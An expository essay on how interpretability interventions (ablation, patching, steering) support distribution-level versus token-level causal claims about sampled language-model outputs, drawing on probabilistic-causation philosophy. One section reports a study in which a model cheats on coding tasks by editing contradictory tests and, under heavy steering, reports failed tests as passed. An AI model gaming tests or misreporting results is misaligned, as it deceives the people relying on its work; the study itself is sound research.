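# Token-level versus distribution-level causation for sampled neural network outputs

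## How a language model picks a word, and two questions about its cause

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a separate procedure, the sampler, draws one at random. Researchers who study these networks' internals often change a pattern of activity and check whether the probabilities change. If they do, the pattern has an effect at the level of the distribution. Whether the pattern caused the particular word the sampler drew is a question about token-level causation, in which one particular event causes another.

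Suppose a user asks a model a yes-or-no question and the model outputs "yes". Just before sampling, "yes" had a probability of 0.6 and "no" had 0.4. A certain feature, meaning a pattern of activity that researchers take to carry some content, was active inside the network. When an experimenter reruns the network on the same question with that feature switched off, the probability of "yes" is 0.2. Two people who agree on both probabilities can still disagree about whether the feature caused this "yes" or only made "yes" more likely.

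### From the prompt to a text token

The pieces of text are called text tokens. They include words, parts of words, symbols, numbers, and a special marker that ends the output. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) describe generation as a loop. The network turns the text so far into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, the sampler draws one text token from that distribution, the text token is added to the end of the text, and the loop starts again.

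The network's part ends in a list of scores. It condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers, a vector h, and computes from h one score for each text token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, write them as Eh + b, where the matrix E holds a row of weights for each text token and b holds a constant for each. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and the logits need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

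P(w) = exp(z(w)/τ) / Σ exp(z(v)/τ)

Here z(w) is the logit of text token w, the sum runs over every text token v in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the user or operator sets. Only the gaps between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change any probability. In the example, "yes" is 1.5 times as probable as "no", so at temperature 1 its logit is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With the feature off, "yes" is a quarter as probable as "no", so its logit is lower by about 1.39. Switching the feature off therefore lowers the logit of "yes" relative to that of "no" by about 1.79.

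Temperature widens or narrows the gap. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap of 0.41 doubles and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.6 to about 0.69. At a temperature of 2, the gap halves and the probability falls to about 0.55. High temperatures flatten the distribution, and temperatures near zero put almost all the probability on the most likely text token. Many systems also remove less likely text tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely text tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability passes a threshold p.

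The sampler then draws the next text token. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats the sampler as a function of two inputs, the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1. A simple sampler assigns "yes" the range from 0 to 0.6 and "no" the range from 0.6 to 1, so a random number of 0.37 yields "yes". Other samplers produce the same probabilities differently. The Gumbel-max sampler, for example, adds random noise to every logit and picks the token with the highest total.

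In an autoregressive model, the network computes each new distribution from the prompt and every token the sampler has drawn so far, so one draw can change all the distributions after it. In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model that has named blue as its favorite color goes on to mention the sea. When "purple" replaces "blue", it goes on to mention lavender instead.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, splits each step into two processes, producing the distribution and sampling from it. The randomness comes from the sampling, since producing the distribution is arithmetic that gives the same probabilities for the same text, apart from rounding differences.

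### Greedy decoding, where the two questions nearly merge

An operator can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software take the token with the highest probability at every step. This procedure is called greedy decoding. The model then behaves, at least approximately, like a mathematical function from prompts to texts. Beckers reports general agreement that one can find out what such a model would have output under other conditions by setting up those conditions and running it.

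Under greedy decoding, the model picks the most probable word, so it outputs "yes" with the feature on (probability 0.6, against 0.4 for "no") and "no" with it off (0.8, against 0.2 for "yes"). These two runs show both that the feature shifted the probabilities and that this "yes" depended on it.

But the two questions can have different answers. If switching off the feature had lowered the probability of "yes" only to 0.55, the softmax probabilities would have changed, but the model would still have output "yes".

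The word "nearly" is also needed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 instead of 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation at temperature 0 to this effect. A server processes users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When two text tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how such differences in early text tokens can lead to quite different chains of reasoning.

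In any case, greedy decoding is not always desirable or available. Chatzi and colleagues cite several lines of evidence that deterministic choice makes a model's output worse, and some providers do not allow it. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models through one interface, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a user requests any temperature other than the default. Any explanation of such a model's output has to account for a random draw.

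### Representations and interventions

To get from the prompt to the logits, the network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, at each layer. A representation is a pattern in these activations, such as a direction or a feature, that researchers take to carry some content. Researchers intervene on a representation by setting it to a chosen value and leaving the rest of the computation as it is. For example, they can switch a feature off by setting it to zero. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes such an intervention as do(h := h̃).

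Another intervention is to copy in an activation from a different run. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the network first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and then "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift in that context. Researchers measure the shift in several ways. *For What Reason* (2026), for instance, compares the gap between the logits of two candidate answers.

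### Two senses of "token"

Philosophers used the word "token" before computer scientists did. C. S. Peirce introduced it in 1906 for a single thing or an event that happens once, in contrast to a type, which can have many instances. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, illustrates the contrast with a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note has two words if one counts types and four if one counts tokens.

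The word "token" has two meanings here. Engineers call the entry "yes" in a model's vocabulary a token, but in Peirce's sense it is a type, since the sampler can draw it any number of times. The "yes" that appeared on one user's screen at one moment is a token of that type. "Token-level causation" uses Peirce's sense, so the term would also apply if the effect were a whole essay or a car crash.

Philosophers draw a corresponding distinction between general causal claims, which concern a range of possibilities, and singular ones, which concern what happened in one case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer", which mentions no one in particular, with the claim that Jill's heavy smoking during the 2000s caused her lung cancer. In singular claims, "cause" is a success verb, so the claim about Jill implies that she did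 smoke heavily and did develop lung cancer.

Distribution-level claims about a language model resemble general causal claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer", but they can be much narrower, covering only a single prompt at a single step of generation. They are still distribution-level because the effect they describe is a set of probabilities rather than an outcome.

For the running example, the distribution-level claim is:

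> Given this prompt, switching the feature off lowers the probability that the next text token is "yes" from 0.6 to 0.2.

And the token-level claim is:

> On this occasion, the feature's being active caused the model to output "yes".

If the sampler had drawn "no", the distribution-level claim would still be true, because it doesn't depend on the draw, but the token-level claim would be false, because "yes" would not have occurred.

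Lawyers often state claims of this second sort in "but for" terms, saying that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's action. The but-for form of the token-level claim is that the model would not have output "yes" on this occasion if the feature had been off. Not everyone agrees that every cause has to pass this test. An advantage of the but-for form is that it has a definite place in the standard classification of causal questions.

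### Pearl's three levels

That classification comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts causal questions into three levels and gives each its own notation.

| Level | Notation | Everyday question | Question about the "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y ∣ x) | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | How often does the model output "yes" when the feature is active? |
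| Intervention | P(y ∣ do(x), z) | Will aspirin cure my headache? | How probable is "yes" on this prompt if someone switches the feature off? |
| Counterfactual | P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | The feature was on and "yes" came out. Would "yes" have come out with the feature off? |

Pearl's rule is that information from one level cannot by itself answer questions from a higher one. A record of many conversations might show that "yes" is common when the feature is active, but the wording of certain questions could cause both the activation and the answer. An experimenter can rule out that explanation by keeping the prompt fixed and switching the feature off by hand, which is how the figure of 0.2 was obtained. In Pearl's notation, this figure is P("yes" ∣ do(feature off), prompt). The distribution-level claim compares it with the 0.6 of the undisturbed run,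 so it is a claim at the level of intervention.

The but-for claim needs the expression in the bottom row of the table, P(yₓ ∣ x′, y′). Here x′ and y′ stand for what actually happened (the feature was on and the model output "yes"), and yₓ stands for what would have happened under the alternative x, with the feature off. The expression for an intervention has no term for the outcome that actually occurred. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) presents the move from the intervention expression to the but-for expression as a move from marginal to joint outcomes. An experiment gives the chances of "yes" and "no" with the feature on and, separately, with it off, whereas the but-for claim concerns the outcomes under both conditions together, on a single occasion.

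Pearl thinks experiments cannot settle such questions because nobody can take patients who have had a drug and rerun the trial on them without it. A language model seems to be an exception, because the experimenter can restore the exact prompt, switch off the feature, and run the network again.

Nothing random happens before the draw, so a second run with the feature off shows what the probabilities would have been in the original run. It doesn't show which token the original run would have output, because an ordinary second run also makes a new draw. If the second run outputs "no", either the feature or the new random number may have made the difference. Even with the feature left on, four runs in ten would output "no". Ravfogel and colleagues write that interventions "only allow us to sample unrelated new observations".

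Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction. They count evidence from switching components off, or from copying activations between runs, as interventional, and they treat any question about what would have changed in "this exact generation" as counterfactual. To answer a counterfactual question, they argue, a researcher has to infer the hidden factors that helped produce the original run, then hold them fixed while making the change. Standard patching experiments make the change without a model of the hidden factors. This objection is weaker under greedy decoding, where the program itself supplies nearly all of the required model. With a sampler, the random numbers are a hidden factor, and what it would mean to hold them fixed depends on how the sampler uses them.

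Ravfogel and colleagues observe that for questions about association and intervention, how the sampler works doesn't matter as long as it produces the right probabilities. Counterfactual questions are different, because two samplers can have the same output probabilities under every possible intervention but differ in what they would have produced on a given occasion. Beckers, who discusses changes to the prompt, denies that we need to look inside the sampler. On this view, the draw is random, the "yes" that came out carries no information about what a draw from a different distribution would have produced, and running the model again is a valid way to find out what might have happened.

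## What an intervention on a representation measures

Most causal evidence about representations comes from experiments like the one in the running example, which compare a model's output with and without an intervention. Researchers differ in how they change the activation and in what they measure. The choice of measure can affect how large an effect appears, and sometimes whether one appears at all.

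### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes the information in an activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, as the experimenter did to switch off the feature in the example. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero is not a special value for most activations.

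Patching replaces an activation with one from another run, as in the Eiffel Tower example. Researchers can patch in two directions. In noising, they run the model on a normal ("clean") prompt and insert an activation from a run on an altered ("corrupted") prompt. If the answer gets worse, the original activation was necessary to maintain it. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and insert an activation from the clean run. If the answer recovers, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

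Noising and denoising can pick out different components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. Noising picks out both components, since breaking either one spoils the completion. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because restoring the copied "Nobel" doesn't help when a random word has replaced "Peace". Noising can miss components too, for instance when a backup component takes over.

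Steering adds something to the activation instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α is the strength of the intervention. To find v, researchers often average the activations over examples that have some property and subtract the average over examples that lack it. They then compare runs at different values of α, including zero.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used all three methods to test whether Gemma 3 27B stored its confidence at the line break after an answer, before it reached the request for a rating. They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Steering at the line break moved the rating up or down. Overwriting the answer with averaged activations lowered the rating to the bottom class,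 and patching the original activation back in at the line break partly restored it. Mean ablation at the line break partly disrupted the rating. The same interventions one text token later had no real effect.

The replacement value affects what such a result means. Kumaran and colleagues point out that an average of high- and low-confidence activations need not represent medium confidence, just as averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give "mediocre". Their ablation therefore compares a model that has the information with one that has an uninformative substitute.

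### What researchers record

Let P be the distribution without the intervention and Q the distribution with it, and let z and z′ be the corresponding logits. In the running example, a is "yes", b is "no", and the temperature is 1.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | Causal claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit difference | [z(a) − z(b)] − [z′(a) − z′(b)] | 1.79 | The representation changes the odds of a against b |
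| Change in probability | P(a) − Q(a) | 0.40 | The representation changes how probable a is |
| KL divergence | Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)) | 0.38 nats | The representation changes the distribution as a whole |
| Change in behaviour rate | k/n − k′/n′ | about 0.40, with many runs | The representation changes how often the behaviour occurs |

In the last row, k of n runs without the intervention show the behaviour (here, answering "yes"), as do k′ of n′ runs with it. All four claims are relative to the prompts in the experiment and the value the experimenter put in.

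The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so if switching off the feature lowers it by 1.79, the odds are divided by six. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when measures disagree. The network builds its logits largely by adding up contributions from its components, so a component that adds 1 to the difference usually does so whatever the others contribute. The measure is also unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, which is why *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it.

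Measuring an intervention by the logit difference between two answers also has weaknesses. An intervention that only damages the model tends to even out the distribution, which looks like an improvement if the model had favored the wrong answer. The difference between "yes" and "no" can also change greatly while the model is almost certain to output "perhaps".

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages ln(P(w)/Q(w)) over all text tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probability in the undisturbed run. In the example it is 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about 0.38 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is never negative, and it doesn't identify which text tokens gained and which lost. Because of the weighting, it can also be small even when the probabilities of rare text tokens change greatly. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that it can be close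 to zero while logits differ substantially. Suppose an intervention raises one text token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales the others down evenly. The token's logit rises by about 6.9 relative to the rest, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 nats.

### The same push from different starting points

Softmax makes changes in probability hard to compare. Adding 2 to a text token's logit multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, wherever it starts. The change in its probability depends heavily on the starting point:

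| Probability before | Probability after adding 2 to the logit | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | +0.06 | +1.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.38 | +0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.9986 | +0.009 | +0.009 |

The push has its largest effect in the middle row when measured in probability, and in the top row when measured in log probability. Both changes are close to zero in the bottom row. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme case, a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which increases the log probability by only 0.01 nats but the log odds by about 9.2.

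The choice of metric can change the result of an intervention. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. Their ratio for the importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. Logit difference is better for studying what a component contributes, while probability is closer to what users will see.

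### When the most likely text token changes

Some measures record only the most probable text token. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao et al., 2025) describes one called interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers first propose a simple algorithm that the network might be following. For example, an algorithm for judging whether an item's price lies between two bounds might check each bound separately and combine the results. The researchers then patch in the supposed result of one check from another prompt, decode the network's output into a token, and compare it with the algorithm's prediction. The accuracy is the share of cases that match.

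Whether the top text token changes can be a poor measure of how far the distribution moved. If an intervention lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55 in favor of "no", the logit difference falls by about 2.7, but "yes" remains the top token. If it lowers "yes" from 0.501 to 0.499, the logit difference falls by only 0.008, but "no" becomes the top token. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares a model's outputs under different numerical implementations, likewise notes that how easily the top text token changes depends on its margin.

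Under greedy decoding, only the second shift changes the output, even though it is tiny and the first is large. Under sampling, the first shift has the larger effect in practice. The total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|, is 0.40 for the first shift and 0.002 for the second, so the second barely changes what users receive. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that when many components contribute, a threshold measure can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the answer past the threshold.

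### How a change in activations becomes a change in probabilities

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, follow a small push through the network in two steps. The first goes from activations to logits. A matrix J, the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each logit changes as each number in the activation changes, so a push v changes the logits by roughly Δz = Jv. The second step goes through softmax. For a single text token a, it comes to:

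ΔP(a) ≈ P(a) × (Δz(a) − average Δz)

The average is over the whole vocabulary, weighted by probability, so a text token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. It gains little if its initial probability is low. For "yes", the formula predicts a change of 0.6 × 0.4 × (−1.79), or −0.43, when the feature is turned off, and the true change is −0.40. For the text token that started at 0.01, the formula predicts a gain of 0.02, while the true gain is 0.06. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it is reliable only for small changes.

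Shafran and Geva then ask how far a push promotes a concept, meaning a set of text tokens that express it. They rewrite the first-order effect as a product of three factors:

- Capacity is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another.
- Responsiveness depends on the probability m that the concept's text tokens already have. It equals √(m(1 − m)), which is largest at one half.
- Alignment is the correlation between the logit changes and membership of the concept's set.

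In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering toward a concept suppressed it. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to text tokens already in the top 2.5%.

One of their prompts is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They pushed toward "green" at different positions and estimated the effect on the next text token. The final position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but the push was poorly aligned there (0.14, against 0.88 at the earlier word "green"). The estimated effect was 3.2 times larger at the earlier word. Since the same direction in the same model can have a much stronger effect at one position than at another, a distribution-level claim has to specify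 the context.

### A representation with almost no effect

A representation can carry information about the output distribution without affecting it much. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this for entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ P(w) ln P(w)

In the running example, the entropy is 0.67 nats with the feature on and 0.50 with it off. Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted activations from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into bins by the entropy of the output that followed, then averaged each bin. The averages formed an orderly curve, so the activations encoded the entropy.

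They then steered the model toward each of 20 bins, which covered entropies from 0 to 0.93 nats. If the representation controlled the entropy, output entropy should have followed the bins with a slope of about 1. The slopes were 0.011 on chat prompts and 0.035 on web text, and output entropy moved by 0.04 and 0.06 nats across the whole range.

A representation of surprise behaved very differently. Surprise is −ln P for the text token the model has just read, so it is high when that token was improbable. Steering toward high-surprise bins raised the output entropy and steering toward low-surprise bins lowered it, by roughly the size of the bin.

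The surprise test pushed less far toward each bin than the entropy test did, but it intervened at layers 0 to 39 rather than only layers 4 to 20. These differences could explain some of the contrast in results, and another way of extracting an entropy direction might work better. But for the entropy direction tested, decoding succeeded while steering barely worked. Showing that a network represents something therefore does not establish that the representation affects the output distribution, let alone that it caused a particular word.

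### Effects on a whole text

Many questions, such as whether an agent cheated, are about the whole output rather than any single token. To answer them, researchers run the model many times and count how often the behavior occurs. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. They extracted a direction for "this task is going badly" from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly. Without steering, the model cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting increasing amounts of the direction lowered the rate to 83%, 39%, 10% and finally 0%. On a second task, where the model cheated 41% of the time, adding the direction raised the rate to 75% and then 87%.

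A behaviour rate is an estimate and needs an error margin, unlike a logit difference, which can be computed directly from one pass through the network. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues use Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions. Under this method, no cheating in 20 runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

The cheating rate also doesn't show how an intervention worked or whether the result is desirable. At the dose that reduced cheating to 39%, the model still recognized that the tests were contradictory, and it kept submitting genuine fixes in its honest runs. At the dose that reduced cheating to 0%, the model could hardly recognize failure. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even just after a message that the test had failed.

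Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, give a formal definition that fits such cases. In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes. "The text is about politics" is an event in this sense, since every possible text either belongs to the set or does not. An intervention has an active causal effect on an event A if the probability of A under the intervention differs from its ordinary probability. To measure the size of the effect, they use a score:

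S(A) = f(P(A ∣ do(intervention))) − f(P(A))

The function f sets how much weight to give changes near 0 and 1. With the simplest choice, f(x) = x − ½, the score is the plain difference in probability. For the cheating rates of 97% and 39%, it is −0.58.

Park and Zhou intervene on the prompt in their language-model example, and the size of the effect depends on which other prompts are used for comparison. Requesting a politically progressive text greatly raises the probability of a progressive text but hardly affects the probability of a conservative one, because few texts are political at all. Compared with other prompts that ask for something political, however, the same request makes a conservative text much less likely.

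The "event-level" definition compares two probabilities of an event, which is a set of texts that the model might produce. Despite its name, it does not define token-level causation. Park and Zhou state that they deal only with population-level quantities.

### The missing random draw

None of these measures takes the random draw as an input, so their values in the running example would be the same if the sampler had drawn "no". Kumaran and colleagues read the ratings from the highest logit, so their experiments had no random draw.

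Researchers sometimes estimate these quantities from sampled text tokens. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, for example, shows how to estimate a KL divergence this way. But the samples serve only to approximate an average, and other samples would work as well. Behaviour rates are also averages over samples. Each run in Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' experiment had its own random draws, and a run in which the unsteered model cheated added one to the count whatever those draws were. The 97% and 39% rates are therefore not enough to determine whether that run would have been honest under steering with the same random numbers.

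## Why raising a probability is not the same as causing an event

Turning the feature on raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.6, but that doesn't settle whether the feature caused a particular "yes". If raising the probability were enough, the feature would count as a cause every time the model output "yes" with the feature on. Philosophers have developed theories of causation based on raising probability since the 1950s. These theories work well for general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer", but they face stubborn counterexamples when applied to single events.

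### Causes as probability raisers

In its simplest form, the idea is that C causes E if

P(E ∣ C) > P(E ∣ not-C)

Patrick Suppes, who published a full theory of this kind in 1970, adds that C must happen before E. He calls an event that meets both conditions a "prima facie" cause. In *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality*, Suppes (1984) illustrates the idea with an old study of cholera. Of 279 inoculated people, 276 (98.9%) escaped the disease, compared with 473 of 539 uninoculated people (87.8%). Inoculation is therefore a prima facie cause of escaping cholera.

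Some prima facie causes are spurious. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable, but only because low air pressure causes both. Once we know the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm. Hidden factors can also make a real cause look harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which smokers mostly live in the country and city pollution causes more lung cancer than smoking does. Smokers might then have less lung cancer overall than nonsmokers, even though smoking raises the risk in both places.

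Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms responded by holding other causes fixed. In Cartwright's version, C causes E if

P(E ∣ C and B) > P(E ∣ not-C and B), for every background B

Here B is one possible combination of the other factors that affect E. B must exclude anything that C causes. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, comparing people with the same amount of tar will hide the effect of smoking.

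Experiments on a language model meet these requirements unusually well, because the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the feature. Each prompt is in effect a separate background, and a feature that favors "yes" on one prompt may favor "no" on another. The warning about tar also applies, because the feature affects the output only through the distribution. If we hold the distribution fixed, the feature makes no further difference to the chance of "yes".

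### Tending to cause and actually causing

In the early 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished how strongly one event tends to cause another from the degree to which it actually caused it. In *Causal Propensity*, a later review of this work, Good writes Q(E:F) for the tendency of F to cause E. For example, if F is a captain's order to a firing squad and E is the target's death, the order has this tendency whether or not the target dies.

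Elliott Sober makes a similar distinction in *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation* (1986), an exchange with David Papineau. Smoking could be a "property cause" of heart attacks even if nobody smoked, whereas a "token cause" and its effect must both have occurred. Even if Harry smoked and then had a heart attack, the smoking may not have been the token cause. It may have raised his risk while something else caused the attack.

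Philosophers disagree about how closely the two relations are connected. Ellery Eells gave a separate theory of each. His theory in *Token-level probabilistic causation*, a chapter of a 1991 book, covers only events that actually occurred. Hitchcock (2004), in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, finds this separation hard to accept, since whether one event caused another surely has a lot to do with whether events of the first kind tend to cause events of the second.

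Sober suggests that the connection is one of evidence. Under what Sober calls the Connecting Principle, the stronger the tendency, the better the support for the claim that C caused E on an occasion when both occurred. The strength of the tendency is the average difference that C makes to the probability of E:

m = Σ [P(E ∣ C and B) − P(E ∣ not-C and B)] × P(B)

The sum runs over all backgrounds B. We should use everything we know about the case, so if we know Harry's age and diet, the relevant population is people of that age and diet. For a language model, we usually know the exact prompt, which leaves a single background. In the running example, m is therefore 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This is a degree of support on a scale from −1 to 1, not a 40% probability that the feature caused the "yes".

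Intervening on a system does not remove the difference between raising an event's probability and causing the event. As Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026) point out in *From Type to Token*, the experimenter changes one particular system, but the standard output is still a distribution.

### Lewis and chances that would have been lower

David Lewis's theory concerns single events from the start. Lewis first defined causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause, and in 1986 extended the definition to a world with chance in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, E causally depends on C if:

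- C and E both occurred;
- at the time of C, the chance of E was x;
- if C had not occurred, the chance of E at that time would have been at most y;
- x is much greater than y.

C causes E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E. The chain may have only one link.

Lewis compares the actual situation with the most similar one in which the candidate cause C did not occur. This rules out many spurious causes. Suppose Barney smokes, coughs and develops lung cancer. In the most similar situation without the cough, Barney still smokes, so his chance of cancer is the same and the cough is not a cause of it.

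Switching off a feature and leaving everything else alone approximates Lewis's comparison well. With x at 0.6 and y at 0.2, x is plausibly "much greater" than y, although the phrase has no exact threshold, so on Lewis's account the feature plausibly was a cause of the "yes". The account requires that the model output "yes", but how the sampler arrived at that output doesn't matter.

### The vase and the golf ball

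Hitchcock describes two gunmen who shoot at a Ming vase. Each has a 50% chance of hitting it, independently of the other, and any hit will shatter it. The first gunman hits and the second misses. The second shot raised the probability that the vase would break from 50% to 75%, but it clearly did not cause the vase to break. In a version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Billy's throw raises the probability that the bottle will break from 50% to 95%, but his rock misses and Suzy's breaks the bottle.

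A cause can also make its effect less likely. Salmon's *Probabilistic Causality* (1980) quotes the standard example, which Deborah Rosen invented. A golfer's ball hits the limb of a tree near the green and bounces straight into the hole. If we had known in advance only that the ball would hit the tree, we would have thought the golfer less likely to make the shot. Yet the ball went in because it hit the limb in just that way.

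Rosen's case is extraordinary, but Salmon thinks people get results "the hard way" all the time. In the dice game craps, a player has slightly less than an even chance of winning. After a first throw of 4, the chance falls to one in three, yet the player may still win by throwing another 4.

Philosophers disagree about whether the squirrel's kick caused the hole-in-one. Some think it did, some think the ball went in despite the kick, and others think both are true (Helen Beebee, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hazards*, 2022).

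Sober takes the first view and compares the squirrel case with one of Cartwright's, in which someone sprays a healthy plant with defoliant. The plant survives even though the spray made that less likely, and nobody would say that the spray caused it to survive. In both cases an event lowers the probability of an outcome that then happens, but only the kick seems to be a cause. Sober concludes that probabilities alone probably cannot define token causation.

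### Describing the events more finely

In the golf ball example, Suppes recommends describing the cause more exactly. A ball that hits a tree will probably not go in the hole, but a ball that hits it at exactly the right angle almost certainly will. Suppes admits that nobody could give this description until after the shot. Salmon considers the approach ad hoc and doubts that it would work for every example.

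In Salmon's example, an excited atom starts at energy level 4. It drops to level 3 with probability 3/4 and to level 2 with probability 1/4. It then drops to level 1 with probability 3/4 from level 3, or 1/4 from level 2. Otherwise it skips level 1 and goes straight to the ground state. The probability of reaching level 1 is therefore (3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4), or 10/16. Suppose an atom goes from 4 to 2 to 1. Many people would call that a causal chain, even though being at level 2 lowered the probability of reaching level 1 from 10/16 to 4/16. If the transition probabilities are all there is to know, no finer description is available in which being at level 2 raises that probability. Suppes accepts the consequence and denies that the sequence is causal.

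Describing the effect more finely can rule out some probability raisers that are not causes. Hitchcock imagines that Barney smokes, spends a lot of time in the sun, and develops skin cancer. Smoking raised the probability that Barney would get some kind of cancer, but not that he would get skin cancer, so it was not a cause. This is less convincing for the vase. The second shot may have very slightly raised the probability that the vase would break into exactly those pieces, or it may not have. We don't need to find out which to know that the second gunman did not break the vase.

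Hitchcock prefers another answer to the golf ball case, specifying what the cause is compared with. In Hitchcock's version, the golfer slices the ball badly and it bounces off a tree into the hole. The slice raised the probability of a hole-in-one compared with not swinging, but lowered it compared with a clean hit. We can therefore say that the slice caused the hole-in-one if the alternative is not swinging, and that the ball went in despite the slice if the alternative is a clean hit.

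The choice of alternative also matters in medicine. In an example from Hitchcock's *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (1993), patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose of a drug and 0.9 on a strong dose. If the placebo and the strong dose are equally common, patients who do not get the moderate dose recover with probability 0.55. The moderate dose then seems to hinder recovery, although it is better than the placebo. Naming the alternative solves this problem, but it does not help with the vase, because the second shot raised the probability of shattering compared with the natural alternative of not shooting.

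### Following the events in between

The remaining replies rely on what happened between the cause and the effect. One separates the paths by which a cause acts. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis (a blood clot), but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too, so a pill may lower a woman's overall risk. In Igal Kvart's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* summarizes, we can take into account that she did not later become pregnant. Given that fact, the pill raised the probability of thrombosis.

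This approach also gives the right answer about Billy. Billy's throw could have broken the bottle only by his rock hitting it, and the rock missed. If we hold the miss fixed, the bottle is equally likely to break whether or not Billy threw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this works only if the model has a variable for whether each rock hit. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle breaking, Billy's throw wrongly comes out as a cause.

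Eells instead follows the probability of the effect over time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the theory, there are four possibilities:

| How the probability of E changes around C | Eells's verdict |
|---|---|
| It rises at C and stays higher until E | E happened because of C |
| It falls at C and only gradually rises afterward | E happened despite C |
| It is the same just before and just after C, and only gradually rises afterward | E happened independently of C |
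| It rises at C, but falls back to its old level or lower before E | E happened autonomously of C |

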